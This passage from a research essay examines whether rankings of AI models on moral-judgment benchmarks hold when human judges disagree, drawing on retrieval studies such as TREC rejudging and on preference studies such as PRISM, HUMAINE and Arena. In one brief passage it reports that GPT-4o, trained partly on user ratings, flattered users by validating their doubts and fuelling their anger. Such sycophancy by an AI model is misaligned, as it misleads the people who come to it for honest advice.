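Adding scenarios helps with random errors but does not solve this problem. If the new scenarios have the same mix, they only make it more certain that A wins under one camp's judgments and B under the other's. If the judgments also contain random errors, these multiply both leads by 1 − 2e, which makes the reversal harder to see but does not remove it.

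The usual retrieval test can miss such a reversal. Suppose we follow Voorhees and pick a judge at random for each of 1,000 scenarios, drawing equally from the two camps. About half of the 300 contested labels would come from each camp, so the camps' preferences would largely cancel out. If A leads by 14 scenarios on the uncontested part, and A and B give different answers on 90 of the contested scenarios, B would overtake A in only about 6% of the mixed label sets. A swap probability of 0.06 makes the ranking look stable, even though one whole camp ranks B first. Detecting the reversal requires scoring the models separately under each camp's labels.

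### Where search-system rankings broke

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* simulates both kinds of disagreement on real search systems. Webber and colleagues used the TREC-4 rejudging to estimate how often a new judge reverses a label, then generated 1,000 artificial label sets with each of several models of disagreement. In the simplest model, the chance of a reversal did not depend on where the systems had ranked the document. These random reversals cut the systems' scores to half or less of their scores under a real second judge, but the drop was fairly even across systems. The resulting rankings had a mean tau of 0.91 to 0.92 with the real second judge's ranking.

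In the more realistic version, the chance of a reversal depended on rank. The real second judges had almost always confirmed relevant documents that many systems placed near the top, and had overturned about half of those near the bottom. Adding this pattern brought the simulated scores much closer to the real ones, but tau fell to between 0.85 and 0.87. Webber and colleagues traced the drop to documents that many systems retrieve. These tended to stay or become relevant, which rewarded systems that resembled the rest and penalised unusual ones, such as those with hand-built queries.

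The rank pattern also helps explain why the real TREC rankings were so stable. Judges agree most about the relevant documents at the top of the lists, where labels most affect average precision, and each score averages over many documents and topics. Still, Goldberg and colleagues note that Voorhees saw some systems change places when their mean average precision differed by as much as 10%. A verdict benchmark has only one answer per scenario, so it is less protected from disagreement between judges.

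All of Voorhees's TREC-4 judges had similar backgrounds. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared judges with different expertise, using topics from a TREC track on searching within an organisation. "Gold" judges had written the topics and knew the task, "silver" judges knew the task but had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges had done neither. According to Sanderson, the bronze judges were participants in the track, so they were presumably motivated. Agreement between the groups was low. Silver judgments still produced a ranking of the runs similar to the one from gold judgments, but bronze judgments did not.

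Bailey and colleagues described the differences in scores and rankings as "consistent but small", and concluded that test collections are "not completely robust" when judges differ widely in expertise. In another version of the abstract, apparently earlier and held in NIST's records, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) called the collections "somewhat robust" and wrote that bronze judges may be able to stand in for experts, with some caution. The evidence seems to have supported either wording. The consistency of the differences matters more here than their size, because purely random errors would not repeatedly favour the same runs. A possible explanation is that non-experts rely more on surface signs of relevance, such as matching words, and so reward systems that do the same.

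Expertise may not be the decisive difference, however. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) served as the gold judges for a new web search collection with 10,333 topic-document pairs, and two bronze judges also assessed each pair. They concluded that the bronze judges' motivation and training may matter more than whether a judge is gold or bronze. The bronze judges judged more documents relevant than the gold judges did. When the gold judges reconsidered the documents that only bronze judges had judged relevant, they decided almost half were relevant after all. Having a reason to look for oversights this time may have raised that share, but the result still casts doubt on treating every disagreement with the expert as an error.

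Judges can also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *On Judgments Obtained from a Commercial Search Engine* (Yilmaz, Kazai and colleagues, 2012), three groups judged 1,603 web results for 100 TREC topics, half from 2009 and half from 2010. The groups were NIST's judges, a search engine company's trained judges, and untrained crowd workers. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings of each year's runs.

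| Groups compared | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and search engine company | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| NIST and crowd workers | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Search engine company and crowd workers | 0.93 | 0.78 |

In 2009 the choice of judges made little difference to the rankings. In 2010, NIST's judges and the crowd workers put 23% of the pairs of runs in opposite order. Yilmaz and colleagues offer two explanations. The 2010 runs had very similar scores, so even random disagreement could reorder them. NIST's judges also had a description of what the searcher wanted, while the other two groups saw only the query and could accept documents that fitted any reading of it. Both of those groups gave the top grade to quite a few documents that NIST's judges marked "non-relevant".

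The first explanation probably accounts for some of the drop, because tau also fell between the two groups that had the same instructions. The second applies to moral scenarios. A judge who reads that someone refused to pay for a brother's graduate school may assume the person is rich, or that the brother once paid for theirs. If a benchmark leaves such details open, judges with the same values can give opposite verdicts.

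The TREC Legal Track is an example of a third kind of failure. Its interactive task modelled the search for documents in a lawsuit, and teams put a lot of human work into their runs, such as labelling documents to train software. Teams could appeal a relevance judgment to an authority on the topic, who then decided. Webber and colleagues report that these corrections greatly changed the systems' relative scores. They say the result of such a comparison can depend on whether one agrees with the people who developed a run or the people who judged it.

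A run like that reflects its makers' idea of relevance. If the judge shares that idea, the run gains on every document where opinions differ, which is a difference in p in the formula above. Similarly, developers train language models on the judgments of people they hire, so a model may do well on a benchmark partly because those people and the benchmark's judges think alike. Parry and colleagues make a related point about search, that a system that does worse under new judges may have overfitted to the original judges' preferences.

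### Why generous judges did more harm

In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) tested the effect of large, systematic errors by some judges. They used the methods of TREC's Million Query track, which spread limited judging over a very large number of topics. Averages were robust to these errors, but the rankings could be greatly affected.

Goldberg and colleagues simulated judges with different personalities, including optimists, who accept too many documents, and pessimists, who accept too few. They report that the pessimists gave the best overall results, even though the systems' scores were lower. Webber and colleagues likewise summarise the finding as showing that rankings stay stable under conservative judges but are disrupted by liberal ones.

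This is largely because relevant documents are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are relevant. A strict judge who misses 30% of the relevant documents and makes no other mistakes labels 35 documents relevant, all correctly. A generous judge who finds all 50 but also accepts 10% of the other 950 adds 95 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the documents this judge labels relevant are irrelevant. The generous judge's error rate is a third of the strict judge's, but it applies to 19 times as many documents.

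These rates are close to real ones. Webber and colleagues estimate that one of the new judges at TREC-4 rejected 38% of the documents the original judge had accepted and accepted 8% of those the original judge had rejected. The newly accepted documents made up 7.5% of the pool, and the newly rejected ones only 3.1%.

How much harm the wrong labels do depends on the measure. For precision, by Goldberg and colleagues' formula, this generous judge multiplies the gaps between systems by 0.9 and the strict judge multiplies them by 0.7, so the strict judge does more harm. The generous judge does more harm when the measure also depends on recall. Suppose systems A and B each return 100 documents, and A finds 40 of the 50 relevant ones while B finds 30.

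| Labels | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40/50 = 0.80 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| Strict judge, errors spread evenly | 28/35 = 0.80 | 21/35 = 0.60 |
| Generous judge, errors spread evenly | 46/145 = 0.32 | 37/145 = 0.26 |
| Generous judge, errors mostly on documents B retrieves | 50/145 = 0.34 | 70/145 = 0.48 |

When a generous judge's errors are spread evenly, A's lead shrinks from 20 points to about 6, but A stays ahead. In the last row, the wrongly accepted documents are of a kind that B tends to retrieve, perhaps because they repeat the words of the query. B's list contains 40 of them and A's only 10, which puts B ahead. A strict judge can also reverse the order, but makes only 15 errors, and these would have to remove at least 11 more of A's relevant documents than of B's.

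When a verdict benchmark's two answers are equally common, strictness and generosity should matter about equally. The asymmetry returns when judges look for something rare, such as a seriously harmful piece of advice among 1,000 mostly acceptable answers. A judge slightly too ready to call advice harmful could then fill the list of failures with false alarms, and a model that often discusses sensitive subjects would probably receive a disproportionate number of them.

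### A good correlation can hide a failure at the top

In 2001 Ian Soboroff of NIST, with Charles Nicholas and Patrick Cahan, tried ranking runs without human relevance judgments. Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that the idea came from surprise at Voorhees's result. If human judges could differ so much without upsetting the ranking, perhaps random labels would also work. The researchers picked documents at random from the TREC pools, labeled them relevant and ranked the runs. Sanderson reports that this ranking correlated relatively well with the official one, but it put the most effective runs in the middle or near the bottom.

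Labels assigned by coin toss correspond to e = 0.5 in the formula for random disagreement, which should wipe out every gap between systems. The correlation must therefore have come from something other than relevance, and in 2003 Aslam and Savell identified it as popularity. At TREC-8, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document in the pool, compared with three for each non-relevant one. Random selection favoured documents that appeared in many of the submitted lists, so a run scored well if it resembled the others. This lowered the scores of both poor runs, which returned non-relevant documents that no other run had found, and the best runs, which found relevant documents that the others had missed.

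Soboroff calls the result a popularity contest. The ranking separated weak systems from average ones, and most pairs of systems in a table are pairs like these. But it was wrong about which system was best, which is what people usually consult a ranking to find out.

Kendall's tau can stay high even when the best system falls far down the ranking. If 33 systems keep their order except that the best one drops to 17th place, only 16 of the 528 pairs change, and tau is 0.94, the same as the average in Voorhees's TREC-4 experiment. In a table of 50 AI models, the best could fall to last place and tau would still be 0.92, above the usual threshold of 0.9. Anyone interpreting a high tau therefore also needs to check directly whether the leading models keep their places.

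### Which kind of disagreement to expect in value judgments

Some disagreement about values is surely random, because judges misread scenarios, get tired, and answer the same question differently on different days. But much of it should be systematic, because people's moral views tend to be consistent. Someone who puts honesty before kindness in one scenario will probably do so in the next, and models can also differ consistently in which values they put first.

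Even in retrieval, some disagreement reflects two reasonable readings of a topic. Sanderson describes work by Chen and Karger, who treated the different judgments from TREC-4 and TREC-6 as equally legitimate. They showed that a system designed to return varied results found more documents that satisfied at least one of the judges. Goldberg and colleagues, by contrast, treat disagreement at eBay as mostly error, because a product usually either matches the shopper's query or doesn't. But they also recommend finding out why judges disagree before assuming that someone is wrong. For a query such as "gps", a shopping page, a government site and an encyclopaedia article could each be the right answer. Moral dilemmas are much closer to the "gps" query than to product search.

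This argument rests on how moral opinions work, and it does not establish that rankings of AI models actually change with the judges. The rate of agreement can't show whether they do, either. Two judges who agree on 70% of scenarios could each be making random errors 18% of the time, which would shrink every gap between models by about a third but leave their order unchanged. The judges could also be making no errors but belong to the two camps in the example, which also agree on 70% of scenarios yet rank the models in opposite orders.

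Whether a ranking holds depends on how the models' answers line up with the judges' disagreements, which has to be measured for the particular models being compared. If the models all answer the contested scenarios alike, changing which camp's judgments are used raises or lowers every score together, and the order holds however large the contested share. Rankings of closely matched models are much easier to reverse. If one model leads another by half a point on the uncontested scenarios, but the other sides with one camp five points more often on the contested ones, a contested share of just over 9% is enough to reverse their order when that camp's judgments are used for scoring.

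## Do rankings of AI models hold when people disagree about values?

A change of judges can reorder AI models only if the judges disagree, and on moral questions they disagree a good deal. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, three judges said what someone should do in each of 100 dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas collection. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and reporting it may end the friendship. The judges chose an action twice, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading the bad consequences of each option. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.32 the first time and 0.36 the second, so uncertainty about the consequences can't explain most of their disagreement.

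The Moral Dilemma Dataset, the collection of 1,618 forum dilemmas from Russo and colleagues, shows how such disagreement affects models' scores. Russo and colleagues had a language model retell 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 without the forum's phrasing. They kept only the 7.2% that no longer looked like forum posts, so that the tested models would be less likely to recall the original verdicts. They then sorted the dilemmas by the share of people who had given the more common verdict. The models came close to human opinion where more than 90% of people agreed, and the gap widened as agreement fell. Pooling several models' answers reduced the average gap to 0.22, but the gap was still about 0.30 on the most evenly split dilemmas.

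Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people share that verdict, and 0.45 when 55% do. With about 32 verdicts on each side, chance alone would give even a model that gave each verdict as often as people do an average gap of roughly 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma. The measured gaps are too large to be explained by chance alone, but they fit the models' tendency to repeat one verdict.

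That habit might help a ranking hold, because scoring against a different camp's judgments can't reorder models that all favor the same side on the dilemmas that divide people. Russo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT models had a significantly smaller average gap than Anthropic's Claude models, 0.25 against 0.28. But all the verdicts came from one English-language forum, and the order could be different with other people.

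### Rankings by region, age, language and topic

Most studies that re-rank models by group of judges ask for general preference, meaning which answer someone likes better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of these studies and comes closest to asking for value judgments. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked for equal numbers of three kinds of conversation: those on any topic, those about the participant's values, and those about something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

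The ranking changed with the participants' location and the type of conversation. Compared with its overall place, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. One model did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while another did the opposite. These models are long obsolete, but the study's design is still unusual in focusing on subjects on which people disagree.

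*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a much larger study of general preference in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models, and chose a winner or a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth.

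All three authors work for Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to participants. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion that a ranking depends on who is asked. PRISM also recruited through Prolific and thanks Gordon for advice, so the two studies are not fully independent. Both studies have released their data, so others can check the results.

HUMAINE provides little evidence about values. People declared a tie 65% of the time on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", one of the four qualities they judged, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. About 70% of the conversations were requests for information, which seldom give a model a chance to behave well or badly. Petrova and colleagues recommend separate tests on sensitive topics and ethical boundaries.

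The largest shifts in rankings come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages and ranked the models separately by language and by language family. In the language-family rankings, the overall top five models were on average 5 to 14 places from their overall positions. Grok 4, one of those five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic.

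However, when the language changes, the questions and answers change along with the judges. Polish voters mostly read Polish answers to Polish questions, so a model may rank low with them because it writes poor Polish. Attributing the shift to the voters' preferences would require different groups to judge the same answers.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, divided 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models by topic instead of by voter, and built a tool that lets users weight the topics themselves. Rankings for some topics, such as home maintenance, were close to the overall ranking, with a Spearman correlation (another measure of how alike two rankings are) above 0.93. For data processing, the correlation was only 0.60. However, these comparisons vary the items being judged, not the people judging them.

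Their analysis does include some value judgments. They identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right. On these prompts, one model, Kimi K2, ranked 16 places lower than overall. Only 6% of all the answers took a side. In 81 decisive votes between an answer that took a side and one that didn't, the one-sided answer won 54% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65%. Voters may not have minded one-sided answers, or those who shared the model's position may have cancelled out those who opposed it. Arena's data don't identify the voters, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

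### How much of the movement is chance?

A group's ranking can differ from the overall one simply because it rests on fewer votes. If a group casts V votes on K models, each model appears in about 2V/K of them. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is then roughly

0.5 / √(2V/K)

| Group ranking | Votes | Appearances per model | Standard error of a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, one demographic group | 1,848 to 2,636 | 132 to 188 | about 4 points |
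| Arena, political and historical disputes | 1,158 | 44 | about 8 points |
| Arena, smallest groups ranked | 50 | 2 | about 36 points |

In the smallest Arena groups, a model's rank is mostly due to chance. The method ranked some pairs of models that were never compared within a group, even indirectly through other models. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing. They also tested each group's ranking on the same votes that produced it, which makes voters in small groups seem to agree more than they do. Language probably has some real effect, since scores were more spread out in language groups than in random groups of votes. But we can't tell from that comparison how many of the 5 to 14 places are due to chance.

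Moondra and colleagues also cite as evidence that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. That much cancellation doesn't require groups with conflicting preferences. If every voter had the same 60% chance of preferring model A to model B, 80% of the votes would cancel out.

Kimi K2's fall of 16 places is also weak evidence. With a standard error of about 8 points, a model can easily move many places when scores are close together. Jung and colleagues also singled out Kimi K2 because it had fallen the furthest of 53 models, and they note that its sample was small.

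The PRISM researchers measured the noise directly by repeatedly drawing 100 participants at random and recalculating the scores. The top ten models were hard to tell apart. The US and UK samples had at least 300 people each, which left at most about 900 for the rest of the world, so most regional samples were probably not much larger than 100. The biggest regional shifts, in Asia and Africa, could be largely due to chance, especially since Kirk and colleagues were reporting the models that moved most. The four-place drop in the US is based on more people, but it is also smaller.

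The age differences in HUMAINE are harder to attribute to chance. The study recruited groups of similar size for age, ethnicity and politics, so chance should have moved models about equally in all three. Even if chance caused the entire 1.3-place shift between ethnic groups, the shift between age groups was more than twice as large. This check is rough, because the statistical method pulls group rankings closer together where the estimated differences are small. But Magistral Medium's ranking also fell as participants' age increased in both countries, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

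### Evidence that rankings hold

HUMAINE also found a clear winner in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. That figure measures confidence about the population's average preference, not agreement between groups. Young Americans still ranked Magistral Medium first. Adding more participants would make the overall winner more certain, but it wouldn't change young Americans' preference.

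A later update, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and data up to June 2026. It argues that how people judge is personal, and that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how they judge. For example, some people tend to choose a winner that they rate better on every quality, while others accept a trade-off. People who judged in a certain way once were 2.7 times as likely to do so again as chance would predict.

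This seems to be good evidence that demographic groups don't have distinct styles of judging, but it is much weaker evidence that they rank models alike. The 1% figure comes from an analysis of how much people wrote in optional comments, and the other tests concern the pattern of their ratings, not which model they preferred.

Even if demographics explained only 1% of people's votes, that could be enough to change a ranking. Suppose a model wins 55% of its votes in one group and 45% in another group of the same size. The variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance of a yes-or-no vote is 0.25, so group membership explains exactly 1%. Yet a difference of ten points is large on a leaderboard. In May 2026, only 50 rating points separated the first model on Arena's website from the fiftieth. On Arena's scale, this means the first would beat the fiftieth with probability

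1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 0.57

Moondra and colleagues report an even lower figure, 0.53. A modest shift in one group's preferences could therefore move a model past dozens of others in the ranking.

Prolific makes the same distinction between individual votes and group averages, and also reports national differences. On average, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. The update attributes this to Americans preferring substance and Britons preferring style. It gives no margin of error for these shifts, and describes comparisons between neighbouring models in the middle of the table as close to coin flips.

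The most direct report that rankings hold across groups comes from marketing. For *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons of marketing insights and campaign ideas from 16 models. The authors, who work for the AI company Springboards.ai, found that the ranking did not change significantly with participants' age or gender. It varied somewhat by country, with Australian and British participants tending to prefer DeepSeek Chat and Americans preferring OpenAI's o3.

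The models were so close that the highest-rated would beat the lowest-rated only 61% of the time. Small differences between age groups would be very hard to detect among models this close, so the lack of significant reordering is weak evidence that none exists. Bhat and colleagues also warn that the group rankings may be unstable. In addition, whether a campaign idea is good is a question of taste, not morality.

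*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports a similar case from science. Human judges compared research proposals from four models and agreed poorly on the winners, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.24. Leaving out any one judge still didn't change the order of the models. This is a weaker test than replacing all the judges, though, because most of the judgments stay the same.

### Voorhees's test on value judgments

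No published study appears to have repeated Voorhees's resampling on a moral dataset. PRISM and HUMAINE don't allow it, because participants chose their own topics and each judged a different conversation.

The Moral Dilemma Dataset would allow this, and could even support a comparison between groups. Russo and colleagues estimated commenters' age, gender and political leaning from the other forums they had posted in. They used these estimates to prompt models to answer like typical commenters, but the estimates could also be used to divide the commenters into groups and score every model against each group's judgments.

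*Moral Safety in LLMs* contains the figures for a very small test. Three judges labeled the same 100 dilemmas before and after reading the consequences, and the paper reports how often 14 models agreed with each set of majority choices. When the models' prompts included the consequences, the rankings based on the two sets had a tau of only about 0.5. When the prompts left them out, tau was about 0.7, excluding one model that answered very few of the dilemmas.

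Both values are far below the 0.88 to 0.96 in the retrieval experiments, but high values were harder to reach in this test because the models' scores were so close. Nine of the 14 models scored between 77% and 81% against the first label set when their prompts included the consequences, and with 100 dilemmas, changing one label moves a score by one percentage point. Since the same people judged both times, the result supports the earlier point about closely matched models more than any claim about groups with different moral views.

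The nearest thing to a full test compares judgments of general preference. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-ranked six models from the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the experts and the crowd still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the experts' judgments and the crowd's put the six models in the same order, a tau of 1. A second dataset, with six other models, gave the same result when Jha compared its authors' judgments with those of outside experts.

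Jha warns that the stable ranking should not reassure us much. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the changed labels had affected the models at random, we would expect a standard deviation of about 1, so at least some of the shift seems to be systematic. Two models next to each other in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. The order held partly because most of the other gaps were wider.

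Jha then calculated how shifts of this size would affect a longer table, with the models evenly spaced over the same range of win rates. The chance that at least one model changes place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with twenty. In support, Jha notes that resampling the real data for six models also gives 28%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real gaps between models were uneven, and applying the same calculation to those gaps gives about 60%.

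Judging a long table by whether any two models swap places is also strict, because a single swap lowers tau only slightly. On Jha's assumptions, the average tau between the experts' ranking and the crowd's would be about 0.90 for ten models and 0.86 for twenty. Both are close to the 0.88 that Parry and colleagues found when they replaced all the judges of a search collection. Agreement would probably be lower on real leaderboards, where models are closer together.

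## Whose value judgments should count as correct?

When two groups of judges rank AI models differently, benchmark makers need a reason to trust one group over the other. Retrieval researchers can trust the person who wanted the information, because a document is relevant if it meets that person's need. At Cranfield, the scientists who wrote the questions decided which papers answered them. At TREC-4, each search topic's author was its first judge. A second judge might be just as careful, but had to guess what the author wanted.

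*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) defines a "gold" judge as someone who knows the subject and had the information need. Such a judge can still be inconsistent. The paper cites an experiment in which judges saw two nearly identical documents for the same need and judged both the same way only 76% to 85% of the time. The author of a topic can be careless, but nobody else is better placed to say what the author was looking for.

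In lawsuits, the authority to decide which documents are relevant comes from a role. One side has to hand over its relevant documents, and a senior lawyer certifies to the court that it has done so. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, calls this lawyer the topic authority. Junior lawyers do most of the reading, and when one disagrees with the topic authority, Webber treats the junior lawyer's judgment as an error, not a second opinion.

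The analogy between search and value judgments breaks down mainly because no one has the authority over a moral question that a searcher has over what is relevant to their own search. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school can say what they wanted to know and whether the reply helped, but neither they nor the brother can make the refusal right or wrong by declaring it so. At TREC, a second judge's labels are an attempt to reproduce the labels of the person who wrote the search topic. A moral benchmark has no such original set of labels for other judges to reproduce.

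The judges in *Moral Safety in LLMs* agreed far more on what would be good for the person in a dilemma than on what the person should do. This may be because the first question concerns one person's interests, as a search topic does, while the second requires weighing those interests against other people's.

### Five candidates

The people affected by a decision bear its consequences, and often know things that a bystander would miss. When a teacher is deciding whether to report a friend for bullying students, the students know best how bad the bullying is. But the friend is also affected, and could lose their job. Many dilemmas are hard because several people's interests conflict, and we don't normally let one party to a dispute decide it. Also, many of the people in benchmark scenarios are fictional, so a judge would have to imagine what they think.

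The user who asks for advice is the nearest equivalent of a topic's author. Where reasonable people disagree, there is a good case for helping users act on their own values. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a review of 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, argues that users or their communities should be able to steer a model within reasonable limits.

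The main objection is that users may reward flattery, since someone who asks "Was I wrong?" often hopes to hear "no". Thomas and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained and evaluated partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from real users with real needs, so they counted as gold, but they helped produce a model that validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger.

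Ethicists have studied moral arguments and are more likely to notice considerations that others miss, but their training has not brought them to agree. Snoswell and colleagues, who include professional moral philosophers, say there are many good theories of moral reasoning and no definitive way to choose among them. The verdicts of a panel of ethicists would therefore depend on which theories its members favoured. Ethicists are better qualified to judge whether an argument is well reasoned than whether its conclusion is right.

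A representative sample of the public has a democratic claim, since millions of people live with the effects of these models. It would also answer an objection that Snoswell and colleagues attribute to Talat and others, that crowd workers don't represent the people a model affects. But a sample still has to be turned into labels, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that different methods give different results, some of them incoherent. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C to the same dilemma:

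| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

When three people each rank answers A, B and C, two may prefer A to B, two may prefer B to C, and two may prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no answer comes first. Majorities can also be consistent and wrong, as past majorities were about slavery.

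Finally, a developer could adopt a written code and have judges apply it. Everyone could read the standard in advance, and disputes about labels would become disputes about what the text requires. The developer would then resemble the senior lawyer, whose view is decisive because the lawyer answers for the result. But the code could be official and still be self-serving or mistaken, and perfect compliance would show only that the model does what its developer wanted.

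None of the five has the authority that a topic's author has over a search topic, so the choice must depend on what the benchmark is meant to show. A benchmark meant to show that a model's verdicts match those of British adults needs a representative sample of British adults, while one meant to show that a model follows its developer's policy needs the policy and people who understand it. Neither benchmark would support the claim that one model is more moral than another without a further argument that the chosen authority is right.

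### What a 6-to-4 split is worth

Even after choosing the judges, a benchmark's makers have to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose ten people judge the refusal to pay for the brother's studies. Six say it was wrong and four say it was not. Three models answer the question many times. The first always says "wrong", the second always says "not wrong", and the third says "wrong" 60% of the time. Their average scores depend on the rule:

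| Rule | Always "wrong" | Always "not wrong" | "Wrong" 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Union: "wrong" if any judge says so | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Intersection: "wrong" only if every judge says so | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Credit equal to the share of judges who agree | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Full distribution: 1 minus the gap from 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Separate label sets for groups X and Y | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

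Majority voting treats a 6-to-4 split like a unanimous verdict. A model gets full credit for agreeing with the six people and none for agreeing with the four, even though the label would flip if two of the six changed their minds.

Union and intersection produce opposite labels from the same ten answers. Across a benchmark, union favours models that are quick to condemn, while intersection favours lenient ones. Union might suit a developer who wants to hear about every possible harm, but it becomes less reliable as judges are added. If each of ten judges independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly condemning a harmless act, union will label about 40% of harmless acts as wrong (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

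Giving an answer credit equal to the share of judges who agree with it still favours the majority's verdict, but by 0.2 points instead of a full point. Contested scenarios therefore count for less than unanimous ones. A model's score also equals the average it would get if the benchmark's makers repeatedly picked one of the ten judges at random and graded against that judge's verdicts, as in Voorhees's resampling.

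Scoring against the full distribution gives the highest mark to a model that changes its answer from one conversation to the next. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe public opinion, but strange for an adviser, since two people with the same problem could get opposite advice by chance. A model that explained the disagreement in a single answer would be more useful, but a benchmark that records only "wrong" or "not wrong" can't give it credit for that.

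The result of the last rule depends on who the four dissenters are. In the table, all five members of group X say "wrong", while group Y says "not wrong" by four to one. If each group had split three to two for "wrong", both would have the same label and separating them would add nothing. The total is 6 to 4 either way, so a benchmark must keep the individual answers for anyone to tell the two cases apart. Separate label sets may not yield a single ranking, but of the six rules, only this one would reveal that the two groups rank the models in opposite orders.

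There is a little evidence from search on how combined judgments compare with an outside judge's. Parry and colleagues combined their two new judges' grades in three ways, ranked the documents by each combined grade and scored the rankings against the original judge's labels. Ranking by the average grade gave an nDCG of 0.81, by the higher grade 0.79 and by the lower grade 0.76. The margins of error were 0.05 to 0.07, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

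### Satisfying at least one judge

In *Less is More*, Chen and Karger (2006) instead treated each disagreeing judge as a user with a legitimate reading of the query, and asked how many of these users a search system could satisfy.

The usual method ranks documents by their probability of being relevant, which maximises the expected number of relevant results. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "Trojan horse" mean the malware and 40% mean the Greek legend. Ten pages on malware give searchers an average of six relevant results, but the 40% who want the legend get none. If one page on the legend replaces a page on malware, the average falls only to 5.8 (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1), and everyone gets at least one relevant result.

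Chen and Karger therefore tried to maximise the probability of at least one relevant result in the top ten. For the first two documents, this is

P(at least one relevant) = P(first relevant) + P(first not relevant) × P(second relevant, given that the first is not)

Once the program has chosen the first document, only the last factor depends on the second, so the program should choose the second as if the first had been irrelevant, the third as if the first two had been, and so on. Finding the best set of ten would take far too long, but this step-by-step method is practical. It also produces variety without a rule requiring it, because a document much like the earlier ones looks less promising once the program assumes they were irrelevant. For "Trojan horse", the method's top ten covered five meanings, compared with two in Google's original top ten.

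On the TREC-4 topics, the usual method satisfied an average of 1.94 of the three judges, and the new method satisfied 2.12. On the TREC-6 topics, which had two judges, the average rose from 1.28 to 1.62. But the new method returned fewer relevant results in total. On a larger set of 249 topics, including those from TREC-6, precision at 10 fell from 0.333 to 0.269.

The new method did better for every judge taken alone, so some of its gains must come from cases where the program had misinterpreted the query, rather than from serving people who disagree. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can score a system against several judges without first deciding which of them is right.

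The idea is difficult to apply to verdicts. A search system can return ten results, but a model asked to choose between "wrong" and "not wrong" can give only one answer. On the 6-to-4 scenario, either answer would satisfy somebody, so every model would get full marks. The idea works better for free-form answers, where a model can explain why some people would condemn the refusal and others would not, but models may learn to list every view without ever helping the user decide.

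### How much disagreement could more context remove?

Some disagreement arises because judges picture different situations. The topics in the 2025 rejudging were bare queries, so Parry and colleagues had each judge write down what they thought the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined a sibling of someone with the condition, wondering how it would affect them. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions and needed only the connection between cerebral palsy and specific types of dysarthria. The second judge rejected almost everything, and agreement on this topic was near chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.06).

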